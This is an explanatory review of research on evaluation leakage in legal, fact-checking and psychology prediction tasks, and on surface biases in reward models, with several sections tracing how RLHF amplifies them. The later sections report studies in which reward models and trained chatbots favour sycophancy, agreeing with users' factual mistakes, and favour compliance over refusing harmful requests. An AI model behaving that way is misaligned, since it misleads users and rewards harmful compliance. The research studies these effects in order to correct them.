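In *AnnoCaseLaw*, Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues (2025) looked for recall of known outcomes in 471 American negligence cases, most of them appeals. Courts decided them all between 1960 and 2021, so every case could have been in the training data of the three language models tested. The models had to predict whether the court upheld the earlier ruling, overturned it, or upheld part and overturned part. Given only the facts and the procedural history, they scored between 0.42 and 0.48 on a version of F1 that gives common outcomes more weight, compared with 0.27 for random guessing.

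The researchers then asked the models to summarise cases from their titles and references alone. In the vast majority of cases the models produced no new accurate information, so the researchers judged the contamination negligible.

That is somewhat reassuring, but in the prediction task the models received passages copied from the published opinion, which could trigger recall where a title does not. The scores also wouldn't require much recall, since a model that remembered about 29% of the rulings and guessed the rest would score roughly 0.48.

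Recall is probably uneven too. When the researchers asked two of the models about the precedents cited in these cases, the answers more often showed an understanding of older cases that had reached a supreme court, probably because people discuss those more online. Sesodia and colleagues describe a Catch-22 in which a model needs training on a lot of law to interpret a precedent, but the more law it is trained on, the more likely its training data is to include the case it is supposed to predict.

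Another check is to compare a model's accuracy on cases decided before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The model cannot have read rulings made after that date, so if it relies on recall, its accuracy should drop at the cutoff. But accuracy can also drop for other reasons, such as the later cases being harder. Suppose a model remembers none of the cases and is right in 90% of easy ones and 65% of hard ones. If 60% of the cases before the cutoff are easy but only 20% of the later ones are, its accuracy falls from 80% to 70%.

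Similarly, the word-sequence model's score on the Strasbourg rulings fell by 0.17 between the 2019 and 2020 cases, even though it could not have read the rulings it was tested on. If a language model with a cutoff at the end of 2019 had shown a drop of that size on the same cases, the drop would have looked like strong evidence of recall.

A language model can also predict less accurately on cases decided after its training cutoff because it doesn't know the newest precedents. That is a weakness in a forecaster, but a different problem from having memorised the answers.

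A better design would also test a second model on the same cases, trained only on rulings from before the test period began. If the later cases are harder, both models should do worse on them. If only the language model does worse, recall becomes a more likely explanation, though outdated legal knowledge could also cause the drop. Predicting pending cases avoids the problem, as long as the model cannot look up the ruling once it appears.

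### A speaker's record that includes the current rating

In fact-checking, a verdict has leaked through a row of counts. Editors at the website PolitiFact rate political statements as "pants on fire", "false", "barely true", "half true", "mostly true" or "true". *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) presents LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 of these ratings that researchers use to train models to predict the rating. Besides the statement, LIAR gives details about the speaker, including a "credit history" that counts how many of the speaker's statements PolitiFact had given each rating except "true".

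The counts include the statement the model is supposed to rate. Wang says so in the paper and tells users to subtract that statement's rating before making predictions.

It is easy to see what happens if they don't. Suppose a speaker has only one rated statement, and the counts are:

| Pants on fire | False | Barely true | Half true | Mostly true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

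The rating must be "false". If all five counts are zero, it must be "true", since that is the only rating without a count. For a speaker with two "false" ratings and one "half true", always answering "false" is right two times out of three. The leak weakens as the record gets longer. Mitt Romney's five counts add up to 176, so a single rating hardly changes them. But LIAR's 3,341 speakers average fewer than four statements each, so many of the records must be short.

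Subtracting the current rating may not be enough, because the corrected counts still depend on the answer. For the speaker with two "false" ratings and one "half true", the subtraction leaves a "false" statement with one "false" and one "half true", and the "half true" statement with two "false" and no "half true". If the training set includes a "false" statement and the speaker's name, a model could add the label back to the counts to recover the speaker's full record, then identify which rating is missing from a test statement's counts. Counting only the ratings that PolitiFact had published before the statement would be safer, and a forecaster would have only those ratings anyway.

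Researchers have used the counts with very different results. Long, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Fake News Detection Through Multi-Perspective Speaker Profiles*, describe them as a record of past speeches. Mifsud, Layfield and colleagues (2021), in *To trust a LIAR*, also trained a model on the counts alone. Neither group mentions subtracting the current rating. Wang does not say whether the experiments in the original paper did so. These are the accuracies on all six ratings, where always giving the most common one scores about 21%:

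| Study | Statement only | Counts only | Statement and counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang | 27.0% | not tested | 24.1% |
| Long and colleagues | 25.5% | not tested | 38.5% |
| Mifsud and colleagues, best model | 28.2% | 44.6% | 48.6% |

The counts did not help Wang's model, perhaps because Wang had subtracted the current rating or because the model used them poorly. In the other two studies, the counts raised accuracy by 13 and 20 points. None of these experiments compared corrected and uncorrected counts, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from leakage and how much from differences in how truthful politicians are.

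Mifsud and colleagues showed how little the statements mattered by shuffling them in the training data, so that each set of counts came with someone else's statement. The models that combined statements and counts lost only one to four points. The model had also correctly rated "true" a statement that one in four homeless people on American streets is a veteran, and it still gave that rating when they changed the statement to say that one in four homeless people is not homeless.

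Even without the leak, the counts are an identity cue, because they describe the speaker and a fact-checker is supposed to judge the statement. Mifsud and colleagues collected true statements from speakers with bad records and false ones from speakers with good records, and used them to test the model that relied only on the counts. It rated all 36 of the true or mostly true statements "false" and 182 of the 188 statements on the false side of the scale "mostly true". The test was designed to make such a model fail, so these numbers don't measure its usual error rate. They do show that its errors harm habitual liars who are telling the truth and people misled by a trusted politician.

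A speaker's PolitiFact record is also a biased sample of what they say. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) notes that PolitiFact may check a politician's controversial false claims and ignore many uncontroversial true ones.

Researchers still use the counts. Parves and Shill (2026), in *Explainable Stacked Ensemble Learning for Fake News Detection using Text and Metadata*, reduced the six ratings to "fake" and "real" and did not mention subtracting each claim's own rating from the counts. Their text model was right 63.1% of the time, a model using the speaker's counts and other details was right 72.8% of the time, and the two combined reached 75.1%. They suggest that journalists look more closely at claims on which the two models strongly disagree. On those claims, the model with the counts was right 79% of the time and the text model only 46%. But a journalist would use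 the tool on claims that PolitiFact has not rated yet, so the counts could not contain the answer. If leakage explains some of that 79%, the tool will be less useful in a newsroom than it was in the test.

Predicting the rating from the words alone remains hard for models of this kind. Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025), in *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection*, tested nine algorithms on the statements alone, and none exceeded 62.4% accuracy on the two-way version. They conclude that bigger models will not help much without outside knowledge. A modern language model has such knowledge, but it may also have read PolitiFact's ratings, so a high score on LIAR could again come from recalling them.

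### Predicting choices without the instructions

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in the preprint *Centaur* (2024), and *Nature* published the study in 2025. They further trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 experiments, all written out as text. Pirolli (2025) reports in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur outperformed the specialised cognitive model for every task. The preprint called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, but the published version toned down that claim.

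Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions, what was on the screen, and the participant's earlier choices and their results. Using past choices is not leakage, since a forecaster would have them too, but they may be so informative that the model can predict well with little else. Suppose an experiment asks people to choose repeatedly between two slot machines, and one participant repeats their previous choice 80% of the time. A program that always predicts a repeat would be right 80% of the time without any information about what the machines are or that they pay money.

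A typical score for Centaur does not exclude this. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives it an average negative log-likelihood of 0.51 on the "two-step task", in which people make choices whose chances of reward change over time. The formula for a single choice is

score = −ln(probability the model gave to the choice the person made)

and lower is better. Giving two options 50% each scores 0.69. For the imaginary participant above, a program that always gave a repeat an 80% chance would score 0.50. Real participants are less regular, so this doesn't mean that such a program would match Centaur. It means that the score alone cannot tell us whether Centaur understood the task.

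Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested this more directly in *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* (2025). They removed the instructions, removed both the instructions and the description of the procedure, or replaced the instructions with a misleading order about which letter to output. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted the participants' choices better than conventional cognitive models did, although it generally did best with the original text. The instructions therefore seem to help, but part of Centaur's lead does not depend on them.

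There are several ways to explain a good score without instructions. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) separates two of them. On the stronger explanation, called history sufficiency, past choices already contain everything the rest of the prompt could reveal about the next one. In symbols,

P(next choice | instructions, stimuli, feedback, past choices) = P(next choice | past choices)

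Under the weaker explanation, format sufficiency, the model uses the recurring layout of the text to locate the choices but ignores what the other sentences say. Removing the instructions cannot distinguish either explanation from a third, in which the model recognises a familiar experiment from the stimuli and feedback and has already learned how people behave in it. To tell the three apart, researchers have to change each part of the prompt separately.

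The best evidence against simple copying comes from Binz and colleagues' own simulations. They let Centaur play the two-step task by itself, so the past choices in its prompt were its own rather than a person's. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* reports that Centaur reproduced the human mix of players, from those who plan ahead using the structure of the task to those who mostly repeat whichever choice was rewarded. A program that only repeated its last choice would not produce any planners, so Centaur must respond in some way to the results of its choices. But it could have learned how people play such games from its training data, so this doesn't show that it would follow an unfamiliar instruction, such as one to lose as much money as possible.

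### Scoring an answer without the question

A reward model can be tested in the same way by hiding the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) did this with reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. These models were trained on labels for whether a solution was correct, not on human preferences, so the results may not carry over to reward models for chatbots.

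The researchers had a language model write several solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. They then repeated the selection with the question removed, and again with the questions shuffled so that each solution appeared under a different one. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over four sets of problems. The reward model chose from 16 solutions in the first row and from eight in the others.

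| Solution writer and reward model | No selection | Full input | Question removed | Questions shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B scoring whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B scoring each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues call the effect of removing the question minor. The first row is weak evidence for that, because selection by the reward models added only 2.1 points even with the full input, so there was little to lose. In the other two rows, selection with the full input added 10.4 and 8.2 points, and removing the question reduced those gains by 3.0 and 1.9 points, or about a quarter.

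A predictor can still do well without the question because a solution often reveals it. If the solution is "6 boxes of 12 pencils make 6 × 12 = 72 pencils", anyone can guess the question and check the arithmetic. But nobody can detect a misreading without the question, such as using six boxes when there were really five.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent and don't rely on the problem statement. The results with shuffled questions are evidence against the second claim. A reward model that ignored the question would have done as well with the wrong question as with none, but the two Llama models lost their entire advantage with the wrong one. A perfect grader would have lost it too. Nearly every solution is wrong for a mismatched question, so the grader would have no good reason to prefer one, and its picks would be correct for the original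 question about as often as with no selection. The Llama models' scores of 24.0 and 23.2 are close to that rate.

The researchers also replaced the numbers in the questions with random ones. This changed the reward models' scores more than removing the question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They measured only the size of each change, not its direction. If the scores of originally correct solutions fell, the drop was appropriate, since those solutions no longer answered the question.

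None of this proves that the models understand the problems. A model that only checked whether the same words and numbers appear in the question and the solution would also react to shuffled questions and altered numbers. A harder test would offer two solutions that use the numbers in the question and contain no arithmetic errors, but only one would answer the question. A model that judges only coherence and matching numbers would have no basis for choosing the right one.

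## Which surface features do reward models mistake for quality?

Most reward models for chatbots learn from people's choices between two answers, unlike the reward models in the shuffled-question test. People can choose an answer for its layout or tone as well as its content.

Training usually starts from an existing language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score. The model then scores both answers in each preference pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula, 1 / (1 + e^−difference), turns the difference between the scores into a probability.

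Suppose A scores 1.3 and B scores 0.6. The difference of 0.7 gives a probability of about 67% that a person prefers A. If the rater chose A, the training algorithm widens the gap by an amount proportional to the remaining 33%. If the rater chose B, the algorithm moves the scores the other way by about twice as much, because the model had given B only a 33% chance.

From this we can work out how much reward a surface feature earns. Imagine a crude reward model that detects only whether an answer contains a list, and adds a bonus *b* if it does. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one. The model fits those choices best when the formula also gives 65.5%, which happens at

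*b* = ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64

Raters chose answers with jargon 54.4% of the time, and the bonus for jargon is about 0.18. The bonus would be the same if raters disliked jargon but chose those answers because people who use it tend to know more.

A reward model processes the whole text, so a feature such as jargon affects the score only to the extent that it helps predict human ratings beyond what the rest of the text already predicts. Because accuracy is hard to check and jargon is easy to detect, the model attributes some of the effect of accuracy to jargon. If the model could measure accuracy perfectly, and jargon merely accompanied accuracy, jargon would add nothing to the score.

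Even a bonus that matches the data can exaggerate people's preferences once developers use the scores to choose between responses. A bonus of 0.18 for jargon means that people choose the response with jargon 54% of the time when all else is equal, but a program that picks the higher score chooses it every time. A cut-off similarly widened the gap between tidy and untidy defendants.

### What the preference data reward

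*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used an algorithm to find features in seven preference datasets, whereas researchers had previously chosen which features to look for. The researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then represented each difference using about four out of 32 learned features, and a language model wrote a description of each feature. A regression estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems.

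These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena (the later name of Chatbot Arena) | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment (value-related chats) | Optimistic, leaves out criticism | +12 |
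| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

The sustainability result probably reflects annotators rejecting off-topic answers rather than expressing a political preference. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, and 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn that sustainability itself is bad, and mark down an answer to someone who asks how to cut their household's emissions.

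The LMArena result on refusals is a different problem because the raters' preference seems to be real. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a harmful request, and users overwhelmingly voted for the other, which often complied. A reward model that learns this preference predicts its raters well. If the developer wants a safe chatbot, the fault is in the choice of raters or in what they were asked to judge.

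Movva and colleagues also tested whether a reward model learns such a preference. They trained one on the LMArena votes, and it scored 8.9% on the safety questions of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where random guessing scores 25%. After they reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, a newly trained model scored 46.2%, with no clear loss on other skills. This is stronger evidence than the regression, which shows only that a feature and a vote are correlated.

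*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports strong preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis in human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models of the time. It also found that adding less than 1% biased data was enough to give a reward model a significant preference for a format.

Not everyone shares these tastes. In Community Alignment, answers written in paragraphs had a much lower win rate than answers with bullet points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. A reward model that gives an answer the same score for every user will favour bullet points for these annotators too.

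### How much further do reward models go than people?

Many people like lists, so a reward model that favours them may be predicting its raters' preferences correctly. It is in error only to the extent that it favours lists more than the raters do.

Length was the first feature that researchers showed in detail to influence reward models much more than human raters. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied WebGPT, a set of human choices between long answers to open questions. Raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. But when the researchers used a reward model trained on these choices to score eight answers to each question, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72.

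To find the cause, they tracked the model's scores during training. For most pairs, the gap between the two answers' scores stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, including in most of the pairs where the model was confidently wrong. The model seems to have learned to rely on length from a minority of easy pairs.

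A correlation of this kind can't show how much of the reward is for length itself, because longer answers may also contain more information. To separate the two, Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual edits. They studied five features, which they illustrate with answers to a question about the benefits of exercise:

- **Length:** the answer makes much the same points in more words.
- **Structure:** a sentence that names three benefits becomes a numbered list.
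- **Jargon:** "healthy blood pressure" becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis".
- **Sycophancy:** the answer praises the user for asking such an insightful question.
- **Vagueness:** several broad claims replace one specific explanation.

For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to add the feature, and rewrote that version to remove it. Rewriting tends to change other things too, such as how polished the text is, so the researchers compared the two rewritten versions with each other and didn't use the original.

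Bharadwaj and colleagues scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data, and asked three people to judge each pair. The first two columns of figures show how often the models and the people preferred the version with the feature, which the paper calls the skew. The last column shows how often the models' choice differed from the human majority's.

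| Feature | Reward models | People | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | below 44% |
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | about 13% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | above 50% |
| Sycophancy | somewhat below people | about 50% | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | far lower | above 50% |

(The limit for length follows from the average disagreement over the five features, which was 39.4%.)

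Structure has by far the highest skew and the lowest disagreement, because people chose the lists about as often as the reward models did. Jargon shows the opposite pattern. The reward models chose it in slightly fewer than half of the pairs, but people chose it in only a fifth. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with people on more than that, so their choices on these pairs were no guide to what people wanted.

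The human verdicts are unreliable for some features. The agreement rates in the paper imply that all three raters made the same choice in only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, after the researchers had excluded ties and three-way splits. Three people choosing at random between two answers would all agree 25% of the time, though the comparison is rough because the raters could also call a tie. Even a perfect reward model would often disagree with majorities like these. The gap in skew for length is better evidence, since random disagreement between raters would pull the human figure towards 50%, and it was 33.7%. Raters agreed much more on vagueness, but those raters were three of the researchers, who knew what the study was about.

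When a reward model disagrees with a human label, the label may be the mistake. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found in *SEAL* that a reward model gave the higher score to the answer humans had rejected in 26% of the pairs in a dataset it had been trained on. They also had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its labels supported the human choice in 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with the human both before and after training, but in only 34% of those where it disagreed both times. This pattern could instead reflect a bias shared by the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo.

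Developers also ask chatbots which of two answers is better, but chatbots have the same problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

### Does the training data explain the excess?

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. The raters in those pairs favored lists and jargon, though their preference for jargon was small compared with its effect on the reward models. Across the five features in the edited pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

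The training data explain reward models' preference for long and vague answers less well. Length and vagueness correlated with raters' choices about as strongly in the training data as in the edited pairs, where people mostly rejected the long and vague versions. The models therefore can't favour these features simply because the raters did. They may have picked up the preference through other features that accompany length and vagueness in natural answers, or from the language models they were built on, but the study did not test either explanation.

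Its proposed fix adds new training pairs. The researchers took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original winner. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, sometimes mixed with a few hundred ordinary pairs.

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap in skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 23 points for vagueness, 17 for jargon and three for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Only the changes for vagueness and jargon were statistically significant.

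The method can overshoot because the answer with the feature loses in every new pair, so training always pushes the reward model to score that feature lower. This helps when the model scores jargon too highly, but if its scores for lists already roughly match people's preferences, the training moves them further away.

### What has changed in newer reward models?

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now select their training data to prevent it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this worked by comparing four recent reward models, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2, with a 2023 model called DeBERTa.

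For each of a set of school maths problems, they prepared a wrong solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a wordier version of the correct one, about 477 words long. A good reward model should rank either correct solution above the wrong one equally often. The table shows how often each model did so, with random guessing at 50%:

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long, after correction |
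| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were similar in length. It scored 83.7% when the correct solution was longer because it chose the longer text. The four newer models do recognise correct solutions, but all of them did worse when the correct one was long. Efforts to remove length bias seem to have overcorrected. However, a language model wrote the long versions, and any mistakes it introduced would account for part of the drop.

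The newer models may penalise length only on tasks like these maths problems. On the varied questions in RewardBench 2, their scores still rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. These correlations don't prove a bias, because longer answers may be better there.

Fein and colleagues found that two other known biases persist, one of which is against uncertainty. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and compared these with wrong answers stated plainly, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. On multiple-choice maths questions, the top-ranked Skywork-Llama model scored the hedged correct answer above the wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The raters in HH-RLHF also tended to reject uncertain answers, so preference data are a plausible source of this bias.

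The other feature is sycophancy, which here means agreement with a user's mistake. The researchers chose questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models scored the user's wrong answer highest between 24% and 63% of the time. This is consistent with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that reward models favor sycophancy slightly less than people do, because that study tested agreeable wording. A reward model can give no extra credit for compliments and still favor answers that repeat a user's factual error.

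Researchers also report two biases not previously described in reward models. Accuracy changed when they moved the correct option within a list of choices, and the newer models generally did better when it came first than when it came last. The models also showed a weak tendency to give higher or lower scores to text that resembles the output of particular language models.

#### Removing a direction

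The correction in the table does not require any retraining. A reward model condenses the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, *h*, and computes its score from that list. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over examples with a feature, such as long correct solutions, and subtracted the average over examples without it. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction *p* that roughly represents the feature. They then replaced each list with

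*h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*

where *p* · *h* measures how far the list points in that direction. The score can then no longer use that part of the list.

The correction worked well for length in three of the four newer models. Skywork-Llama improved by only two points, which could be chance. For uncertainty, every model improved greatly, with Skywork-Llama rising from 26.5% to 68.1%. But the correction also removed some justified preferences. A plain answer is better than a hedged one when it is correct, and on the uncertainty questions Skywork-Llama could answer, it originally scored the plain correct answer higher 100% of the time. After the correction, it did so 60% of the time. Position bias shrank in some models and hardly changed in others.

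Removing the length, position and uncertainty directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The method failed for sycophancy. On one set of questions, it cut the rate at which Skywork-Qwen 8B accepted a user's wrong answer from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the model was wrong and the user was right, the rate at which the model accepted the user's answer also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction represented agreement with the user in general, whether the user was right or wrong.

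### Why does a small bias grow?

Developers train chatbots to give answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what this does to a bias. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) In the ideal result, the new chance of each answer is proportional to

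original chance × e^(*β* × score)

where *β* is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers contain jargon, and they are otherwise as good as the rest. The odds of jargon are 0.25 to 1. With the bonus of 0.18 from before and *β* at 10, training multiplies those odds by e^1.8, or about 6, so 60% of the answers now contain jargon. At 25, which corresponds to the penalty that Singhal and colleagues used, the share is 96%. The raters behind that bonus had chosen jargon only 54.4% of the time.

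Many features of an answer affect its score, but length can account for almost all of the improvement during training. When Singhal and colleagues trained a chatbot with their WebGPT reward model, its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. They then grouped the answers by length and compared scores before and after training within each group. The average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so they attribute just 2% of the gain to anything other than length.

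The 2% is a rough estimate because few of the new answers were as short as the old ones. With a stronger penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the figure was 15%. It was also higher on the other two datasets, at 27% and 53%.

The researchers then dropped the reward model and rewarded the chatbot only for getting close to a target length. AI judges preferred its answers to the original chatbot's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the chatbot trained on the reward model. Any length bias in the judges can't fully explain this result. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time, although it was longer on average than the answers from the chatbot trained only on length.

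Optimisation doesn't amplify every bad habit. Shapira and colleagues prove that it makes a behaviour more common only if, among the answers the chatbot already gives, those with the behaviour tend to get more reward. For mild optimisation, and a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks,

change in the behaviour's share ≈ *β* × *q* × (1 − *q*) × gap

where *q* is the original share and the gap is the difference in average score between answers with and without the behaviour. If the gap is negative, the behaviour becomes rarer. The change is also much smaller when the chatbot hardly ever does the thing in question. With the same gap, it is about 25 times larger at a share of 50% than at 1%. Under strong optimisation the average gap is a less reliable guide, because a few answers with exceptionally high scores can outweigh all the others.

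One study tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user, using questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The study then used best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

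An average over all the questions could hide this, since the fall on one group offsets the rise on the other. A developer who checked only the average might conclude that the reward model had made the chatbot more truthful, even though the chatbot was becoming more likely to confirm certain mistakes.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops sycophancy from increasing and otherwise changes the trained chatbot as little as possible. They did not test the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires developers to know during training which user beliefs are false and to have a program that reliably detects agreement. If the program misses subtle agreement, such as an answer that mentions only the evidence on the user's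 side, training could push the chatbot towards that kind of agreement.

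## Do reward models learn who wrote an answer and who rated it?

The text a reward model sees can contain clues to which chatbot wrote an answer and who rated it, although the model isn't given either name. Chatbots differ in layout and phrasing, and in datasets where the raters also write the prompts, a prompt may reveal something about its rater.

Verhoeven and colleagues looked for such traces by finding out which preference pairs a reward model can predict only if it has trained on them. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, uses the probability that a reward model gives to the rater's actual choice. For each pair,

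counterfactual memorisation = average probability when the pair was in the training data − average probability when it was not

Suppose a rater preferred a one-line answer to a long one. Reward models trained on this pair give the short answer a 90% chance of winning on average, and models trained without it give 30%. The pair's memorisation is the difference, 0.6. If a sensible answer beat gibberish, the averages might be 98% and 95%, and the memorisation only 0.03. A pair that every model gets wrong can also score close to zero, so the researchers also analysed the two averages separately.

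The two datasets are PRISM, with about 57,900 pairs, and the English part of Community Alignment, with 137,000 pairs from about 770 users in India and the United States. In PRISM, a user's first prompt got up to four answers from a pool of 21 language models, and the model whose answer won then wrote all the answers in the rest of the conversation. A single language model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment, so differences between chatbots can matter only in PRISM.

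For each dataset, the researchers trained 25 reward models on different selections of users. Each user's pairs were in 20 of the training sets and missing from the other five. They then labelled every answer with 84 features, such as length, politeness, emotion and whether the answer refused the request, and added what the datasets record about chatbots and users. A small neural network learned to predict the memorisation results from these features, and SHAP estimated how much each group of features contributed. These are the average contributions for PRISM, which are best compared within a column:

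| Feature group | Pairs in training | Pairs not in training | Memorisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which chatbots wrote the answers | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| How strongly the user preferred one answer | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Behaviours such as complying or refusing | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| The user's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Chatbot identity comes first in every column. The reward models ranked the 21 chatbots in much the same order as the users did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85. But when a generally unpopular chatbot wrote the better answer, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on that pair.

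### Why is authorship a tempting cue?

Some chatbots write better answers than others, so a reward model can often predict which answer users prefer by recognising which chatbot wrote it. Suppose users prefer chatbot A's answer to chatbot B's in 750 of 1,000 pairs. A reward model that relies only on recognising A's style is right 75% of the time, but it is wrong on all 250 pairs in which users preferred B's answer.

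When developers use a reward model to train a chatbot, all the answers it compares come from that chatbot, so a model that had only learned to tell chatbots apart couldn't rank them. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models performed worse on PRISM pairs in which one chatbot had written both answers. This isn't conclusive evidence that the models relied on authorship, because two answers from the same chatbot tend to be more alike, which makes the choice harder for any judge.

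It is also unclear how much of the authorship effect is an error. If A's answers are more accurate, a reward model that detects accuracy will score them higher even if it doesn't detect that A wrote them. None of the 84 features measures accuracy, so the regression may attribute some of the effect of accuracy to the chatbot's identity. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that they found only associations, and that showing causation would require controlled edits to the reward models' internal representations. A simpler test would be to have A reword B's answers without changing their content and see whether the scores rise.

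### Did the reward models recognise the raters?

In Community Alignment, the user's background had the second-largest effect on memorisation, after how clear the preference was. Most of this effect came from users with no more than a secondary education. The reward models did much worse on these users' choices when those choices were not in the training data. The users' English and topics were no different from other people's, but around nine in ten had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to bring in less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised a trait of these users, and count the recruitment wave among the shortcuts.

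The result suggests that the reward models memorised individual choices rather than learning a pattern they could reuse. Each training set left out only a fifth of the users, so it still contained about 80% of the second wave. If the models had learned to recognise users from that wave and predict their preferences, this should have helped with the remaining 20%, but the models did badly on them. Tastes may have varied more within the second wave, or its users may have chosen less carefully. The data also can't separate the effect of education from that of recruitment, because nearly everyone in the second wave belonged to the less educated group.

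### What else did they memorise?

The reward models also had to memorise pairs that broke the usual preference for longer answers. In many of the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs, the user had chosen a very short answer, sometimes a single word. The models could predict a user's choice of a compliant answer over a refusal on unseen pairs, but they had to memorise the pairs in which the user made the opposite choice.

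More surprisingly, the pairs that the models memorised most, meaning those that gained most from being in the training data, were easy ones with a clear favourite. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that an ideal reward model would learn general rules for these pairs and memorise only close calls. The Bradley–Terry objective helps to explain the result, because a model can keep lowering its training loss by widening the score gap between two answers it already ranks correctly. For PRISM, the researchers also built the size of the user's preference into the training objective, which would encourage the same thing, but the pattern was just as clear for Community Alignment, where they had not done so.

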